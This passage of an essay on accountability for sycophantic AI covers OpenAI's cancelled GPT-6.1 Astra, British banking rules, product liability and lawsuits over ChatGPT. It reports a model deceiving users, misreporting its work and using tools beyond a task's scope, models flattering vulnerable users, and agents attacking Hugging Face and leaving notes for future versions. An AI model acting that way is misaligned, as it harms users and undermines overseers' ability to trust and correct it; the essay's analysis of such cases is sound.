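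OpenAI had also promised to check more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec. It has since published compliance scores, which are higher for GPT-5.4 Thinking than for GPT-4o. The scores cover many rules at once, so a model could improve overall while becoming more flattering.

At least once, the company kept its promise to announce even subtle updates. Later in August 2025, it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, described the changes as subtle, and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

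It is much harder to tell whether testers now have more influence. In September 2025 OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team into the larger group responsible for post-training. The move could help, because people who notice flattery will be closer to those who choose the reward signals. It could also make them less independent, since they now belong to the group whose work they are supposed to question. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing how often testers' objections have delayed launches.

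### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI already had firmer procedures for dangerous capabilities than for bad behaviour. In August 2026 it expanded its testing of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model in September after strengthening its protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

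The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a better test of the May 2025 promises because its faults were in how it behaved. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them.

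The Journal's report, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), quotes findings that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and pursuing it through obstacles. Rewarding the model for finishing tasks could plausibly have produced both the improvement and the overstepping, though only the training records could confirm this. Similarly, rewarding a model for pleasing users can produce both better answers and flattery.

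The cancellation shows that OpenAI will block a launch over behaviour. In 2025 it had named deception as one possible reason for doing so, and here it gave up an improved product because of deception. This time a named official, Jain, explained the decision, whereas in 2025 the company had written only "we". But Jain's comments don't establish who had the final say.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI would cancel a model for flattery. Users notice and tend to complain when an agent acts without permission, but they may visit a flattering model more often. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), which may have made cancelling easier. A harder test of the promise would be a model that fails only on sycophancy, that users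 love, and that has no obvious substitute.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has used named approvers for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough for a model to go ahead, and staff had a way to report breaches of the policy. Anthropic reports sycophancy results in its system cards, but doesn't state there who would have to stop a model that scored badly.

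Google DeepMind's early 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gave such decisions to internal councils. A council can bring together people who know about training, security and the product, but it also makes it easier for everyone to say afterwards that the group decided, unless the minutes record each member's view and one person answers for the result. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. Of those risks, this is the closest to sycophancy, but it concerns people misusing a model to change others' beliefs on a large scale, not a chatbot telling users what they already want to hear.

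### How British banks name who is responsible

After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has required British banks to name responsible people since 2016.

Regulators must approve a senior manager at a bank before he starts the job. He has a written statement of his responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how all the managers' responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in his area, the regulators can penalise him, but only if they prove that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove they had taken such steps.

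The case most like a bad model update is TSB's move to a new computer system in April 2018, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that a supplier was ready for the move. They did not have to find that he had caused the technical faults himself. Similarly, it would be fair to expect Priya to ask whether anyone had tested the changes to a model together, even though she could hardly inspect every change herself.

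It is unclear how well the regime has worked. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and there was no similar group of British banks outside the regime to compare them with. Regulators have also penalised few senior managers under the regime, which may mean that managers have become more careful or that cases are too hard to prove.

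Under the regime, a bank can't appoint a senior manager without the regulator's approval. An AI company that copied the regime on its own would lack this important check, so it could give Priya's job to someone with no authority, or replace her after she blocks a popular model.

### Why product liability doesn't need a culprit

Few AI companies have to name a responsible person before release, so the question of responsibility may reach a court only after somebody has died or fallen ill. Strict product liability then avoids much of the problem of many hands, because a company that sells a defective product can owe compensation even if it took reasonable care. If a car's brakes fail, the injured driver doesn't have to find the engineer who made the mistake.

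In the hypothetical update where user feedback, memory and fresher data together caused flattery, a plaintiff would argue that the combined product was defective and that the defect contributed to her injury. She wouldn't have to divide the 30 points among the three changes. The company chose to sell the combination, and it is much better placed than she is to test it.

Many of the cases against OpenAI are in California, which has two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in Raine v. OpenAI argue this about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This may be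 difficult for a company that never recorded why it chose a reward signal.

Other claims depend more on what people inside the company knew:

| Claim | What the plaintiff mainly has to show | Internal evidence that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design was unsafe and contributed to the harm | Safer versions that the company could have released |
| Failure to warn | Experts knew or could have known of the risk, and users got no adequate warning | Research on flattery and dependence |
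| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have | Warnings to staff; tests they skipped or ignored |
| Punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud | Who read a warning, how senior they were and what they did next |

The problem of many hands arises again when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages. In California, she needs clear and convincing evidence and generally has to connect the misconduct to an officer, a director or another manager with real authority over company policy. If a junior tester understood the danger but nobody senior did, the company may owe compensation but not punitive damages. It could owe both if a vice-president read the tester's message and launched the model anyway.

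Plaintiffs must first persuade courts that a chatbot is a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as one. But in a case about Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, a federal court in Florida was willing to consider the app a product. The parties later settled. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the California cases have told the court that there is little appellate authority on harm from chatbots.

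### Raine v. OpenAI and the related cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. His parents allege that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to a summary by their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026).

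OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both sides could be right about what is in the conversations, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still agree with a user's darkest beliefs in between. That would not settle whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, which must be decided even under strict liability.

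Adam died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before OpenAI began rolling out HH, the update it later withdrew. HH therefore can't have contributed to his death. Earlier choices, including the training on users' preferences and the original release of GPT-4o, matter more in his case than the decision to launch HH.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). Proving this would help them show negligence and possibly win punitive damages. Their design claims could succeed even if nobody had given an internal warning.

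On 3 February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases, including Raine, and recommended San Francisco as the location (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the coordination, while the Raine family and another plaintiff opposed it. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had harmed anyone.

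The plaintiffs who asked for coordination blame a combination of features: "heightened sycophancy", memory that stores personal details, humanlike mannerisms, and a design that keeps conversations going. This suits a product liability claim, since they can challenge the combination without saying how much each feature contributed.

They also argued that the cases involve the same product and even the same version. Treating the version as the same is convenient for coordinating the cases but may be too simple for deciding causation, because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o. Two people who used it several months apart may have talked to quite different models. The lawyers will need records of the checkpoint, system prompt and memory settings in use on each day to find out what each person experienced.

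The cases also differ in their legal claims. Of the eight that appear in the plaintiffs' motion, five include wrongful death claims and four include claims of negligence per se, where breaking a law can itself serve as evidence of negligence. These figures come from *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that warns readers that the motion is partisan.

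Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and the two deaths led to separate lawsuits. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the federal case about his death to continue, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case about his mother's death would resolve every issue in it (Daily Journal (2026)). Two courts may therefore examine ChatGPT's influence on the same man and reach different conclusions.

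Other suits depend more directly on who knew what. In one group, victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and their families allege that OpenAI officials responsible for public relations, including the executive Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the attacker's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Neither case is mainly about how a model acquired a trait, but a requirement to record overrides in writing could help settle disputes like the one over Tumbler Ridge. A record would show who rejected the safety team's recommendation and why, and if nobody had rejected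 it, OpenAI could point to the absence of a record.

More families sued OpenAI in October 2026, among them the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### What regulators have asked for

State attorneys general asked about sycophancy before they sued. In December 2025 dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and ten other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models before release, admit outside auditors who could publish without the companies' permission, set timelines for responding to harmful outputs, and notify users who had been exposed to them. The letter was not binding, though the June 2026 demand for OpenAI's records went further.

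The eight states that sued OpenAI in October mainly accuse it of deceiving the public about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, so they are not eight independent investigations. The states present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. This purpose will be harder to prove than that the product was unsafe because, as the A/B tests showed, a company can keep selecting flattering models while the people involved think they are choosing helpful ones. The states may not need to prove such a purpose to establish deception, if they can show that OpenAI promised more safety than it had evidence for.

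Public authorities can also require companies to preserve records. Fifteen attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from an incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, including any notes the agents left for future versions of themselves (The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*). A similar order would suit an investigation into why a model flatters users if AI agents had helped choose its training data or reward weights.

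Most rules on reporting AI incidents would reveal little about how a chatbot became sycophantic. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and protects some employees who raise concerns. But it mostly covers catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills more than 50 people. The law might not protect a tester who reported that a model was flattering vulnerable users, although other employment laws might.

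The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more useful here. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents, which can include a death or serious harm to someone's mental health. Under the final version, from July 2025, reports should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including what contributed to the model's outputs. A good report would have to trace the cause back to how the model was trained. But reports go to regulators, so the public may never see them, and a company must first recognise that its model may have contributed to the harm.

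### Whether naming people makes them hide problems

There are serious objections to naming people as responsible. It may make engineers hide problems, which blameless postmortems are meant to prevent. Priya may reject every risky model, or obscure her decisions with defensive paperwork. When something goes wrong, the company can fire her and change nothing else.

The risk of litigation may discourage companies from documenting and fixing harmful traits. A frank note about a model's flattery could help a plaintiff prove negligence, so lawyers may tell staff to write less. Plaintiffs generally can't use a change made after an injury to prove negligence, but California courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases. A company could therefore worry that adding a sycophancy test will look like an admission that the earlier model was unsafe.

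Leaving the reasons for a decision unrecorded is also risky for the company. If it has to prove that a design's benefits outweighed its risks, it will want a record showing that someone weighed them. A written reason also protects a manager who took a warning seriously and made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, because without it a jury may see only the warning and the harm.

The banking rules suggest a way to reduce the danger of scapegoating. They apply to senior people, and regulators must show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, so a bad outcome alone isn't enough. An AI company could adopt the same standard for Priya and promise not to punish engineers who report their own mistakes, but it would also have to protect those engineers from her. Being a named senior manager under the banking rules didn't stop Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, from trying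 to identify the author of an anonymous letter, for which British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018.

The TSB case shows that scapegoating is still possible. Abarca may have deserved his fine, but a bank's board also decides how quickly to change computer systems and whether anyone can delay the move. If Priya asks for another week of testing and the chief executive refuses, the written override should move responsibility to him. That works only if she can keep a copy and someone outside the company can eventually read it.
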